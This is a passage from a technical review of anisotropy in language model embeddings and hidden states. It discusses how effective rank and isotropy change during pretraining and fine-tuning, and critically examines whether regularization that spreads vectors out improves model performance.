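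The ratios also give a rough estimate of how long the affected vectors become. If the other coordinates follow a normal distribution, their median size is about 0.67 standard deviations. In a vector with 2,048 coordinates, one value 2,350 times the median then makes the vector about 35 times as long as an ordinary one. The same calculation gives a factor of about 5 for the smallest model and 30 for the largest. It does not cover outlier dimensions or changes in the lengths of ordinary vectors.

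Suppose one vector in 500 belongs to a first token, all first tokens point the same way, and the other vectors spread over many directions. As the first-token vectors grow, the share of variance along their direction changes as follows:

| Length relative to an ordinary vector | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 35 | 71% |
| 50 | 83% |

The share rises quickly and then slows as it approaches 100%. The curve that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B could therefore mostly reflect the growth of a few vectors, while ordinary tokens changed in some other way.

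Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted the ratio in each layer with a five-parameter formula:

ratio(t) = A exp(−λx) log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step. The formula explained 98.4% of the variation on average across 188 layers. But the paper restricted λ to positive values, so the fitted curve must eventually return to K, even in middle layers where the ratio was still rising. Elsewhere the paper predicts that the ratio in those layers will keep rising, and training ended too early to show which is right.

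They also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's design, such as its depth and number of attention heads. In layers held out for testing, the best method explained 85% of the variation in K, the long-run level, but only about 6% of the variation in γ, which largely sets when the peak occurs. Because they split the data by layer, layers of the same model could appear in both the training and test sets, so the predictions might be worse for a new design.

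### Three phases of effective rank

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the final-layer hidden state of only the last token in each of 15,000 passages of web text, which excluded most first tokens. The passages were up to 512 tokens long. They calculated effective rank from squared singular values, so a strong direction lowers it more than it lowers the version Kulkarni and colleagues used. They also fitted the variances λ(i) along the principal axes to λ(i) ∝ i^(−α), where a larger α means that the variances fall off faster. With 2,048 dimensions, an α of 1 corresponds to an effective rank of about 280, and an α of 2 to about 5.

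Effective rank went through three phases during training in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in two OLMo 2 models. It collapsed during warm-up, then grew two- to threefold, and later declined again. During warm-up, an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B still produced repetitive text unrelated to its prompt. Intermediate layers went through the same phases, and the choice of text, the number of samples and the length of the passages made little difference.

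Further changes sometimes follow the decline. OLMo 2 7B went through another expansion and contraction late in pretraining. In the OLMo 2 1B checkpoints that Li and colleagues used for fine-tuning experiments, effective rank was higher after longer pretraining.

The phases also coincided with changes in what the models could do. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly agreed with simple counts of which tokens follow which in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, came during the contraction. Almost everything about a model changes during training, so this timing does not show that the contraction caused the improvement.

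The strongest directions also contained little of the information needed to answer the SciQ science questions. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten directions from Pythia-1B's representations, its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A fall in effective rank may therefore reflect changes in a few dominant directions more than changes in the directions a model uses to answer questions.

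### A small model with the same phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a simple classifier trained by gradient descent. The classifier multiplies its input by one matrix to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by a second matrix to get the class scores. Frequent classes separated first, and the hidden vectors then spread out as the predictions became more confident. When rare classes began to separate, the stronger of two directions grew faster than the weaker, and effective rank fell.

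The last phase disappeared when all classes were equally common, and also when the hidden vector had three dimensions for four classes, which is enough to avoid the softmax bottleneck. When squared error replaced cross-entropy, effective rank rose and quickly levelled off. These controls suggest that unequal frequencies, a narrow hidden vector and the cross-entropy loss can together produce the contraction, at least in a model with no attention and no nonlinear layers.

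Li and colleagues' mathematical explanation is incomplete. Their theorem shows that each singular value changes at a speed proportional to its current size, which they describe as a bias towards directions that are already strong. But if singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 10%, they become 2.2 and 1.1, and the effective rank stays the same. For the effective rank to fall, the stronger direction must grow by a larger percentage. This happened in the simulation, but it does not follow from the theorem.

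### Why the curves differ

Both studies measured Pythia-2.8B. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that its anisotropy rose and then levelled off, while Li and colleagues found that its effective rank grew for a long period. The choice of tokens may explain the difference, because massive activations affect the first result much more than the second.

The two results could both hold for the same vectors. Suppose the first direction has 20% of the variance and ten others share the rest equally. The effective rank is about 10. If the first direction's share doubles to 40% and the remaining variance spreads equally over a hundred directions, the effective rank rises to about 31, even though the first direction has become more dominant.

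The evidence on late pretraining is more consistent. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension declined in the six decoders they tested, and Li and colleagues found that effective rank declined in most of their models. Long first-token vectors cannot explain either decline, so ordinary hidden states probably lose dimensions.

What happens at the start of training is less clear. Effective rank collapsed during warm-up, but the intrinsic-dimension study reports only an early rise in intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension depends on close neighbours and effective rank on the whole set of embeddings, so one can rise while the other falls.

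The embeddings of common tokens degenerate once the embeddings of rare tokens start to train, and I(W), a measure of the embedding matrix's isotropy, falls as a model trains on more data. In small Pythia models, the output matrix can also change abruptly near the end of training. In Machina and Mercer's checkpoints, however, larger models end training with an isotropic final layer.

### Do gradients follow the surface of the data?

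Bernas and colleagues offer an explanation for why a few directions come to dominate. They assume that hidden states lie, at least locally, close to a curved surface, which the plain-language summary of *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* compares to a thin curved sheet. At any point on the sheet, directions that run along it are called tangent, and directions perpendicular to it are called normal.

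Near a reference point μ, a vector x on the surface can be split into a tangent part v and a normal part n:

x − μ = v + n, where the length of n is roughly proportional to ‖v‖²

On the curve y = s²/2, for example, a sideways step of 0.1 from the lowest point raises the height by 0.005, a twentieth of the step. A step of 0.01 raises it by 0.00005, a two-hundredth of the step.

This affects training because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products:

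B = Σ δ(j) (x(j) − μ)ᵀ

Here δ(j) is the gradient at the layer's output for token j. Each term changes the weights along the input's direction, which is mostly tangent if the inputs lie close to μ. Bernas and colleagues argue that the layer then responds more strongly to tangent directions, which strengthens later gradients along those directions. They expect the effect to be greatest early in training and for frequent tokens, whose vectors they believe stay closest to μ.

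As evidence for the last point, they measured how far each token's input embedding strayed from its average position across checkpoints after warm-up. This distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency in Pythia and SmolLM2, but −0.2 and 0.1 in the two EuroBERT models. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured a different quantity, how much a token's hidden states vary between contexts, and found the opposite relationship in the middle layer of BERT, with more variation for frequent tokens.

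The main experiment covered three encoders and seven decoders, and had three steps:

1. For a given token and layer, pool hidden states from the first 30% of training, subtract their mean and keep the strongest principal axes. These stand in for the tangent directions.
2. Calculate B at checkpoints from the first 30% and the last 30% of training.
3. Compare the average squared size of B along the tangent directions with its average along the same number of directions perpendicular to them.

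The comparison used one fixed set of perpendicular directions and 20 random sets. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (0.048), and the tangent directions reached it in most tests. Bernas and colleagues also used a variant of IsoScore to measure how much more isotropic the gradients became without the tangent directions. The table shows the early and late values, in that order, for three of the models.

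| Model | Type | Gradient ratio, output of first layer | Gradient ratio, input of middle layer | Gain in isotropy, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT-610M | Encoder | 69 → 256 | 21 → 2.3 | 24% → 1.8% |
| ModernCamemBERT | Encoder | 64 → 102 | 66 → 337 | 37% → 190% |
| OLMo-1B | Decoder | 1,200 → 565 | 59 → 22 | 16% → 2.3% |

Removing an equal number of perpendicular directions changed the isotropy score by less than 0.5% in these cases. The paper concludes that the effect weakens late in training and is weaker in encoders. OLMo-1B and the middle layer of EuroBERT fit this conclusion, but ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder, does not, because all its values in the table increased.

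The gradient ratio can be high even without a curved surface. B contains the inputs, so it is normally larger along directions in which the inputs vary more. If the inputs have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the others, and the output gradients δ are random and unrelated to the inputs, the expected ratio is still 100. The random control rules out chance, but not this effect. Repeating the test with shuffled output gradients would show how much of the ratio depends on what the model is learning.

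A second experiment has a similar weakness. Bernas and colleagues found the main directions of each embedding's path across checkpoints, then showed that the embedding's updates lay mostly along those directions. But the updates are the steps that make up the path. A path through ten checkpoints spans at most nine dimensions, and every step lies within them.

The experiments show that the directions along which hidden states vary most early in training often still receive much of the gradient late in training. This supports the idea that the main directions persist, but it does not show that most anisotropy is present early on. The massive activations in Pythia's middle layers are evidence against that, because they grew until the last training step.

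### Fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa

In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) asked whether fine-tuning works by making hidden states more isotropic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are. The models averaged each sentence's token vectors and took the cosine between the two averages. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and I(W) before and after two corrections.

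| Model | Correlation | I(W), original | I(W), centered | I(W), top 12 directions also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 54.1 | 0.000011 | 0.00011 | 0.59 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 0.0041 | 0.0066 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 34.0 | 0.0000025 | 0.083 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 0.00033 | 0.0061 | 0.18 |

The original scores rose more than a hundredfold but stayed far below 1, so Rajaee and Pilehvar concluded that greater isotropy does not explain the better performance. The rise is also hard to interpret because I(W) depends on vector length. In BERT, the logarithm of the score rose from −11.4 to −5.5, which could happen if every vector became about half as long and the angles between them stayed the same.

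Centering reverses the result for RoBERTa, which then scores lower after fine-tuning than before. With the top 12 directions removed, both fine-tuned models score lower than their pretrained versions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have stretched the cloud along more directions, even if it also reduced the common component.

The dominant directions also became more useful. Removing 12 of them raised the pretrained BERT's correlation from 54.1 to 69.2 but lowered the fine-tuned model's from 84.4 to 82.1. Removing the fine-tuned model's 700 weakest directions, out of 768, lowered its correlation only to 82.9. Such a result is more likely for sentence similarity, because the training objective acts directly on the cosine between sentence vectors.

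### Later fine-tuning methods

Li and colleagues measured effective rank through the three stages that turned Llama 3.1 8B into Tülu 3.1, an open model trained to follow instructions:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, raised effective rank steadily.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers, raised it further.
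- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which it earns a reward for answers that a program can check, lowered it.

They explain the rise under DPO by its similarity to contrastive training, which pushes the vectors of different examples apart. The decline in the last stage came with less varied answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model did better after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but the earlier model solved more problems when both were allowed 256.

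This result comes from one sequence of stages in one model, so the order of the stages could matter as well as the methods. Fine-tuning seems to have no general effect on anisotropy, given this result, the results on BERT and RoBERTa, and the finding by Mickus and colleagues that learning to classify embeddings lowers their isotropy.

### Comparing vectors from different checkpoints

A change in the component that hidden states share can look like a change in what a model has learned. Suppose two hidden states share a component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components orthogonal. Their dot product is 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 0.9. Without the shared component, it would be 0.

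If the shared part had a length of 1 at an earlier checkpoint, the cosine would have risen from 0.5 to 0.9 since then, although the distance between the two hidden states stayed the same. Subtracting the mean hidden state removes this effect, as long as the mean is computed separately for each checkpoint, because it changes during training.

The same problem arises when researchers ask how early a model learns a distinction, such as that between positive and negative film reviews. They might compare the average hidden state of positive reviews at an early checkpoint with the average at a late one. If the two averages have only the shared part m, of length 3, in common, their cosine can again be 0.9, which would wrongly suggest that the model had learned the distinction by the early checkpoint.

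The difference between two class means avoids this. If the mean is m + a for positive reviews and m + b for negative ones, then:

(m + a) − (m + b) = a − b

Subtraction cancels the shared part m, even if m differs between checkpoints. If the early a and b are both at right angles to the later a and b, the cosine between the two differences is 0, which correctly shows that the model now separates the classes differently.

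The shared part cancels only if it is the same in both classes. Massive activations can break this condition when one class has longer texts than the other. Suppose the first token of every review has a value of 2,500 in one coordinate, and other tokens have values near zero there. In the average over all tokens, the first token adds 25 to the mean of a class whose reviews have 100 tokens, and 20 to the mean of a class whose reviews have 125. This difference of 5 comes only from the length of the reviews, but it is several times larger than the parts that distinguish the classes, which have norm 1. Leaving first tokens out of the averages removes the difference.

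## Does anisotropy harm a model, and does reducing it help?

Anisotropy makes cosine similarity an unreliable guide to whether two tokens or texts are related. There is much less evidence that it worsens a model's predictions. Penalties that spread vectors out have improved predictions in several experiments, but mostly by small amounts and sometimes against weak baselines. When one penalty made embeddings almost perfectly isotropic during fine-tuning, translations got much worse. In 108 small models, the geometry of the output matrix reflected the training settings more than the quality of the predictions.

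The two kinds of harm are separate because a standard language model never uses the cosine between two tokens' embeddings. It predicts tokens by taking dot products of hidden states with output embeddings and applying softmax. A model can therefore predict well even if its cosines are misleading for comparing words or texts. Geometry can also improve without any change in overall prediction, as when gradient gating made the embeddings much more isotropic but left total perplexity unchanged.

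### Cosine regularization

Gao and colleagues argued that a narrow cone limits a model at both ends. Input embeddings have too little room to represent different meanings, and output embeddings cannot separate the correct token from the others by a wide margin. Their remedy, cosine regularization, adds the average cosine of the tied embeddings to the training loss:

total loss = L + γ (1/N²) Σ cos(e(i), e(j)), with the sum over all i ≠ j

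They set the strength γ to 1 and tested the penalty on a recurrent language model and on transformers for translation. Lower perplexity and higher BLEU are better.

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| WikiText-2, after a second round of training | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| WikiText-2, with a cache of recent words | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| English to German, base model, BLEU | 27.30 | 28.38 |
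| English to German, big model, BLEU | 28.40 | 28.94 |
| German to English, base model, BLEU | 31.00 | 31.93 |

The largest improvement in perplexity, 2.0 points, came from the model with a cache, which gives extra probability to words that appeared recently. In the English–German model, the embeddings also spread around the origin, and their singular values became more even.

These gains do not confirm the argument about margins. A penalty on the average cosine acts only on a direction that the embeddings share, and a model can remove that direction without separating any tokens better. A large set of embeddings normally has a point, the geometric median, from which the unit vectors towards all the embeddings sum to zero. Subtracting this point from every output embedding minimises the penalty and leaves every probability unchanged. In a tied model, the subtraction also changes the vectors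 that enter the first layer, so the gains may come from the changed inputs.

It is also unclear how anisotropic the recurrent language model's embeddings were. Gao and colleagues showed the geometry of the embeddings only for translation. They trained the recurrent model with a form of gradient descent, which does not shift the mean embedding through the output layer as Adam does.

### A proof that the penalty can fail

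Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, repeated the comparison with every model in the same software environment. They had found that a newer version of PyTorch alone lowered one baseline's test perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 56.18 to 54.94. This drop is larger than some of the gains in the previous table, whose language-model baselines Gao and colleagues credit to an earlier paper.

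The next table gives test perplexity on the Penn Treebank. The mixture model averages several softmax distributions. Zhang and colleagues propose Laplacian regularization as the alternative.

| Model | No penalty | Cosine | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 59.14 | 58.94 | 59.07 |
| Recurrent, second round of training | 57.27 | 57.18 | 56.44 |
| Mixture | 56.18 | 56.18 | 55.92 |
| Mixture, second round of training | 54.64 | 54.73 | 54.38 |

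Cosine regularization lowered perplexity by at most 0.2 and once raised it slightly. Laplacian regularization did better in three of the four rows, although it does nothing to remove a common component:

penalty = λ/(2N²) Σ s(i, j) ‖e(i) − e(j)‖²

Here s(i, j) is the cosine between the hidden states from which the model predicts tokens i and j. The penalty depends only on differences between embeddings, so shifting them all equally does not change it. Zhang and colleagues found that s was almost never negative, so the penalty almost always pulls embeddings together, most strongly those of tokens that occur in similar contexts. An improvement in perplexity after adding a geometric penalty is therefore not evidence that the embeddings needed more spread. The differences were also small, with test perplexity on WikiText-2 staying between 62.60 and 63.02 as λ varied between 0.0001 and 0.1.

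Their proof concerns a token that never appears in the training text. For this token, cosine regularization adds a single term to the loss:

ê · c, where c = (2γ/N²) Σ ê(j), with the sum over all other tokens j

The hats denote unit vectors. The term depends on the direction of the token's embedding but not its length, so it cannot stop the embedding from growing without limit. It is lowest when the embedding points directly away from the average of the others. If the other embeddings tend to point towards the hidden states, this may also be a uniformly negative direction, one of those in which the ordinary loss already pushes the token. Both parts of the loss then favour an infinitely long embedding in the same direction, so the penalty reinforces the token's drift.

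A second theorem, meant to cover more general cases, is less convincing in practice. It guarantees that the best embedding is still in a uniformly negative direction if the token's average probability would otherwise exceed about 4γ/N. Zhang and colleagues consider this condition very likely to hold, especially for rare tokens. But with γ at 1 and a vocabulary of 10,000, the threshold is 0.0004, four times an equal share. All tokens' average probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than a quarter of the tokens in a trained model can exceed it. In a well-calibrated model, those would be the common ones.

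### Do better predictions go with more spread?

Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025) studied hidden states rather than embeddings in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. They define dispersion as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity, so high dispersion means low average cosine similarity. For each model, they sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by perplexity and measured the dispersion of the final-layer hidden states within groups of similar perplexity.

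Groups with lower perplexity had higher dispersion in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, on encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the relationship was absent in early layers and grew stronger with depth.

This comparison is between texts within one model, so it does not show that a model with more dispersion predicts better than one with less. Good prediction may cause dispersion, because confident predictions may require more varied hidden states. When the next word is hard to predict, a model can produce much the same broad distribution in many contexts from similar hidden states. It needs different hidden states to give "Korea" nearly all the probability in one context and "States" nearly all of it in another. Difficult passages may also have similar hidden states because the passages themselves are alike, for example if many of them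 are lists or tables.

But confident predictions of different tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues collected 500 groups of 100 contexts, with every context in a group preceding the same ten-word phrase. As Llama 3.2 1B trained, the contexts moved apart within groups as well as between them, even though all the contexts in a group had the same next word.

They also found that sets of questions a model answered correctly had more dispersed hidden states than sets it got wrong. They suggest using this to estimate accuracy without labelled answers. But dispersion is measured across a set of questions, so it cannot by itself identify which answer in the set is wrong.

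In the only direct test of cause, Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an added loss that rewards dispersion. They used validation data to choose the strength of this loss. The table gives test perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Learning rate | 500 steps, ordinary | 500 steps, with added loss | 1,000 steps, ordinary | 1,000 steps, with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 226.1 | 217.5 | 111.3 | 108.2 |
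| 0.0007 | 195.0 | 193.8 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| 0.0005 | 166.2 | 165.6 | 83.0 | 82.0 |

The added loss lowered perplexity every time, but by only 1 to 3 points after 1,000 steps, while halving the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowered it by 28. The lowest learning rate tested was also the best, so a better-tuned baseline might have done just as well without the added loss. The gains were larger when the model trained on both Wikipedia and Python code and the loss pushed the two kinds of text apart, reaching 6% to 15% after 1,000 steps. All of these models were very early in training, so the results may reflect faster learning rather than a better final model.

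### A dispersion loss for small models

Liu and colleagues tested a similar idea on models that had already finished pretraining. They suspected that small models perform worse than large ones partly because their hidden states point in similar directions. Their dispersion loss uses the angle θ(i, j) between the hidden states of two tokens in the same text:

dispersion loss = log Σ exp(−θ(i, j)/(πτ)), with the sum over all i ≠ j

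The loss falls as the angles grow. With τ set to 1, they summed it over all layers, multiplied it by 0.1 and added it to the ordinary loss. They then trained four models on another 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with three random seeds. The table gives the average score on ten language tasks.

| Model | Before further training | Ordinary further training | With the dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
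| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The dispersion loss spread out GPT-2's hidden states and raised the average score by 0.7 to 1.5 points. It also made training about 3% to 5% longer. Among these studies, this one gives the best evidence that spreading out hidden states can help, because it covers four models and repeats each run.

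The reported gain for GPT-2 is probably overstated, though, because Liu and colleagues tried seven combinations of loss strength and τ on the same ten tasks and adopted the best one. The other six averaged 35.34, which would make the gain 0.4 points instead of 0.7. Periodically resetting GPT-2's token embeddings during training, which doesn't directly penalize small angles, gave a score of 35.36, not significantly different from the score with the dispersion loss.

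They also trained two versions of Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, one with the dispersion loss and one without. The loss raised the average score by 1.17 points, from 34.84 to 36.01. Six tasks improved and four got worse. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, gained 7.4 points, almost two thirds of the total gain. Without it, the average gain is about 0.5 points.

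Each version had only one run, and most of the scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per task. With that many questions, sampling error alone is around 3 points per score. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether the dispersion loss helps throughout pretraining.

### Forcing isotropy during fine-tuning

Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, compared three published ways of making a model more isotropic. One was cosine regularization. Another, spectrum control, penalizes the output matrix when its singular values σ(k) differ from a chosen curve that falls slowly:

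penalty = λ Σ (σ(k) − target(k))²

The third trains a second network, called a normalizing flow, that converts hidden states into an evenly spread cloud and can reverse the conversion.

They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard test of language understanding, and ran each experiment three times. In almost 100 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, a calibrated model was significantly better only twice. Chance alone would produce about that many at the 5% significance level they used.

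The results were clearer for translation and summarization. Each cell below gives the score, with I(W) in brackets. Translation scores are BLEU, and summarization scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Task | Ordinary | Cosine regularization | Spectrum control |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Romanian | 26.15 (0.88) | 26.07 (0.88) | 22.94 (1.00) |
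| German to English | 22.81 (0.89) | 23.03 (0.89) | 16.27 (1.00) |
| News summaries | 38.21 (0.95) | 38.21 (0.95) | 37.36 (0.99) |

Cosine regularization changed neither the geometry nor the scores. Spectrum control raised the isotropy measure I(W) to nearly 1 and made the translations much worse. On some GLUE tasks, models with spectrum control gave the same answer for every input. The flow performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning but took 4 to 10 times as long.

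Ding and colleagues advise against using isotropy calibration to improve performance. That conclusion is reasonable for fine-tuning, but the experiment does not show that isotropy itself is harmful. The translation and summarization models already had an I(W) of 0.88 or more, so there was little anisotropy to remove. Spectrum control also requires a specific list of singular values, so a pretrained model has to rebuild its output matrix during a short fine-tuning run. That disruption could have caused the damage. I(W) also rises when embeddings become shorter, so part of the increase may not reflect a change in their direction.

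### Classification needs few directions

For some tasks, a model that performs well should have less isotropic embeddings. In 2024, Rudman and Eickhoff reported better fine-tuning results when they made hidden states less isotropic. Mickus and colleagues found that IsoScore fell as embeddings formed clearer clusters by class.

The geometry of clusters explains why. Suppose a classifier has C classes and fine-tuning draws the vectors of each class into a tight cluster. The C cluster centres, measured from their mean, span at most C − 1 directions. Nearly all the variance then lies in those directions, so in a space with d dimensions, and at least as many dimensions as classes:

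IsoScore ≤ (C − 2)/(d − 1)

With three classes and 768 dimensions, the isotropy score cannot exceed 0.0013. A penalty that pushes such a model toward isotropy works against separating the classes.

The bound hardly matters for next-token prediction, because the classes are the vocabulary entries, and these number 50,000 or more and outnumber the dimensions. A fall in isotropy during fine-tuning on a task with a few classes is therefore weak evidence about whether anisotropy harms a language model.

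### 108 models under controlled conditions

Most of these experiments change a model's geometry and its training at the same time. Kulkarni and colleagues examined how the two are related by training 108 OLMo-style models, varying the batch size, weight decay, learning rate, final learning rate and amount of data at each of six model sizes. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and hidden sizes of 64 to 768. They trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code.

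Models with a higher effective rank in the output matrix usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the loss, before and after controlling for the training settings. A negative value means that models with a higher score had a lower loss.

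| Measure | Correlation with loss | With settings controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the output matrix | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Average cosine of output embeddings | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| I(W) of the output matrix | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Effective rank of final hidden states | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Average cosine of final hidden states | 0.39 | −0.03 |

The correlations with effective rank in the first column mostly disappear in the second, and the one for hidden states falls to about −0.01 after a simple adjustment for model size and amount of data. The first column alone is therefore weak evidence that a high effective rank is good in the output matrix and bad in the hidden states. When Kulkarni and colleagues predicted the loss of held-out models, no geometric measure raised the explained variation by more than 3 percentage points beyond what size, data and computation already explained.

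The training settings affected geometry and loss in different ways:

- Larger batches raised effective rank, but the loss fell and then rose again as the batches grew.
- Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank. The smallest models nevertheless predicted best with weak weight decay.
- Keeping the learning rate at 10% of its peak at the end of training preserved a higher effective rank and gave a higher loss than letting it fall to zero.
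- More training data improved both. Kulkarni and colleagues used larger batches for the longer runs, so data was not the only difference.

The batch-size result may partly reflect the number of updates. With 8 billion tokens, a batch of 32 texts allows about 122,000 updates and a batch of 512 only about 7,600. If Adam shifts the output embeddings a little at each step, they had 16 times as many steps to drift in the models trained with the smaller batch.

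Controlling for the settings could also hide a real effect. If weight decay lowers the loss by raising effective rank, comparing only models with the same weight decay would miss that benefit. The study therefore shows that effective rank is a poor predictor of loss once the settings are known, but it doesn't rule out that rank affects loss. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would require changing the rank directly while keeping everything else fixed.

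The other limitation is that the models are small. A loss of 5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148, which is weak by current standards. Among the largest models, the correlation between effective rank and loss was still −0.48 after controlling for the settings, while in the five smaller sizes it was not significant. With only 18 models per size, this difference could be chance, but it could also mean that geometry matters more in larger models.

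### Rounding, fine-tuning and forgetting

A very low effective rank seemed to do the most harm after quantization, which rounds a trained model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. Among the smallest models, those with a lower effective rank had a higher loss after quantization. Some models with 4 million parameters and weak weight decay predicted well despite an extremely low effective rank, but predicted badly after quantization.

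Low rank may not be the cause even here. Weak weight decay lets weights grow large, and rounding a matrix with a few very large weights loses more detail in the small ones. After controlling for the settings, the correlation between effective rank and loss after rounding was only −0.21. According to the paper's appendix, the least affected models tended to have a lower effective rank, which contradicts the main text.

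Effective rank did not reliably predict how well the models learned from further training on Python code or mathematical web pages. It was also only weakly related to how much they forgot. After fine-tuning, models with very different output matrices had similar losses on the kind of text they were first trained on. Models with weak weight decay, which had the lowest ranks, tended to do best.

### How the measures relate

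The 108 models also show that one measure is only a partial substitute for another. Output matrices with a low effective rank usually had a high average cosine, but so did some with a high rank. I(W) stayed near 0.5 in most models and fell mainly when weight decay was weak. The final hidden states varied much less than the output matrix and had low average cosines, so measuring one set of vectors gives little information about the other.

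Additional runs changed one part of the design at a time. The table shows three of these comparisons for the 28-million-parameter model.

| Version | Loss | Effective rank | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.97 | 74% | 0.79 |
| Trained on C4, a set of web pages | 6.64 | 75% | 0.76 |
| Normalization after each block | 4.95 | 76% | 0.76 |
| Tied input and output embeddings | 5.00 | 81% | 0.69 |

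Changing the training text raised the loss by 1.67 but hardly affected the geometry. Tying the input and output embeddings changed the geometry more than the other two variations did, but raised the loss by only 0.03. At 75 million parameters, tying again lowered the average cosine, from 0.66 to 0.56, and the loss fell by 0.03. The untied matrices may have higher cosines because, in an untied model, adding the same vector to every output embedding doesn't change the ordinary loss.

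### When cosine similarity misleads

People use cosine similarity outside the model, for example to find documents that match a query. A common component makes all the scores high, but it does not always change their order. Take again vectors with a shared part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, an own part of length 1. If the own parts of two texts have a cosine of s, the full vectors have a cosine of:

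(9 + s)/10

Two closely related texts with an s of 0.8 score 0.98, and two unrelated texts with an s of 0 score 0.90. The best match still ranks first, and only a fixed rule such as "treat anything above 0.9 as a match" would fail.

The order can change when the own parts differ in length. Suppose the query's own part has length 1 and the collection contains two documents:

| Document | Length of own part | Cosine of own parts with the query | Cosine of full vectors |
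|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 2 | 0.8 | 0.930 |
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0 | 0.936 |

The unrelated document now ranks first because its vector is close to the shared direction and so has a high cosine similarity with every other vector. Subtracting the shared part restores the right order. Outlier dimensions that vary between tokens can also change the order, and standardization often corrects this better than centering.

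Search and clustering methods based on Euclidean distance avoid part of the problem, because adding the same vector to every embedding does not change the distances between them. This may be one reason a 2023 case study of text clustering, which Kulkarni and colleagues cite, did not find anisotropy harmful.

The same caution applies to nearest-neighbour language models, which search a store of earlier hidden states for contexts like the current one. Li and colleagues propose using the most dispersed hidden states for this search. In four GPT-2 models, the output of the last attention block was more dispersed than that of the last feed-forward block (0.67 against 0.21 in GPT-2 Medium), and earlier research had found that the attention output often worked better. But Li and colleagues compared only two candidates per model, so this is weak evidence that the attention output works better because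 it is more dispersed. The last feed-forward block may add outlier dimensions that both lower the dispersion and distort the search.

### Why a better similarity score does not mean the model was impaired

Researchers usually center vectors after running the model, by subtracting the vectors' mean from each one. This doesn't change the model's weights or predictions, so any improvement in the similarity scores shows that cosine was a poor way to compare the original vectors. It doesn't show that anisotropy impaired the model itself.

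A layer inside the model can make the same correction for itself. If it multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a bias b, then for any mean μ:

W(x − μ) + b = Wx + (b − Wμ)

If a layer works well on centered vectors, it can work equally well on the original ones with a different bias, which training can learn. Softmax cancels a shift shared by all output embeddings, and attention weights do not depend on the mean key.

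Correcting for a common component can have drawbacks. Normalization fixes the length of each vector, so a large common component leaves less length for everything else. If the common component makes up 90% of the squared length, the remaining part is only about a third as long as it would be without it, and later weights must be about three times as large to compensate. In low-precision arithmetic, a shared shift that makes all the scores large can also make rounding errors significant. Either effect could harm a model, but only measuring the loss or task scores can show whether it does.

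Coupled Adam removes most of the embeddings' common shift during training. In its largest test, cosine similarities between embeddings agreed better with human ratings of word similarity, but the loss hardly changed.
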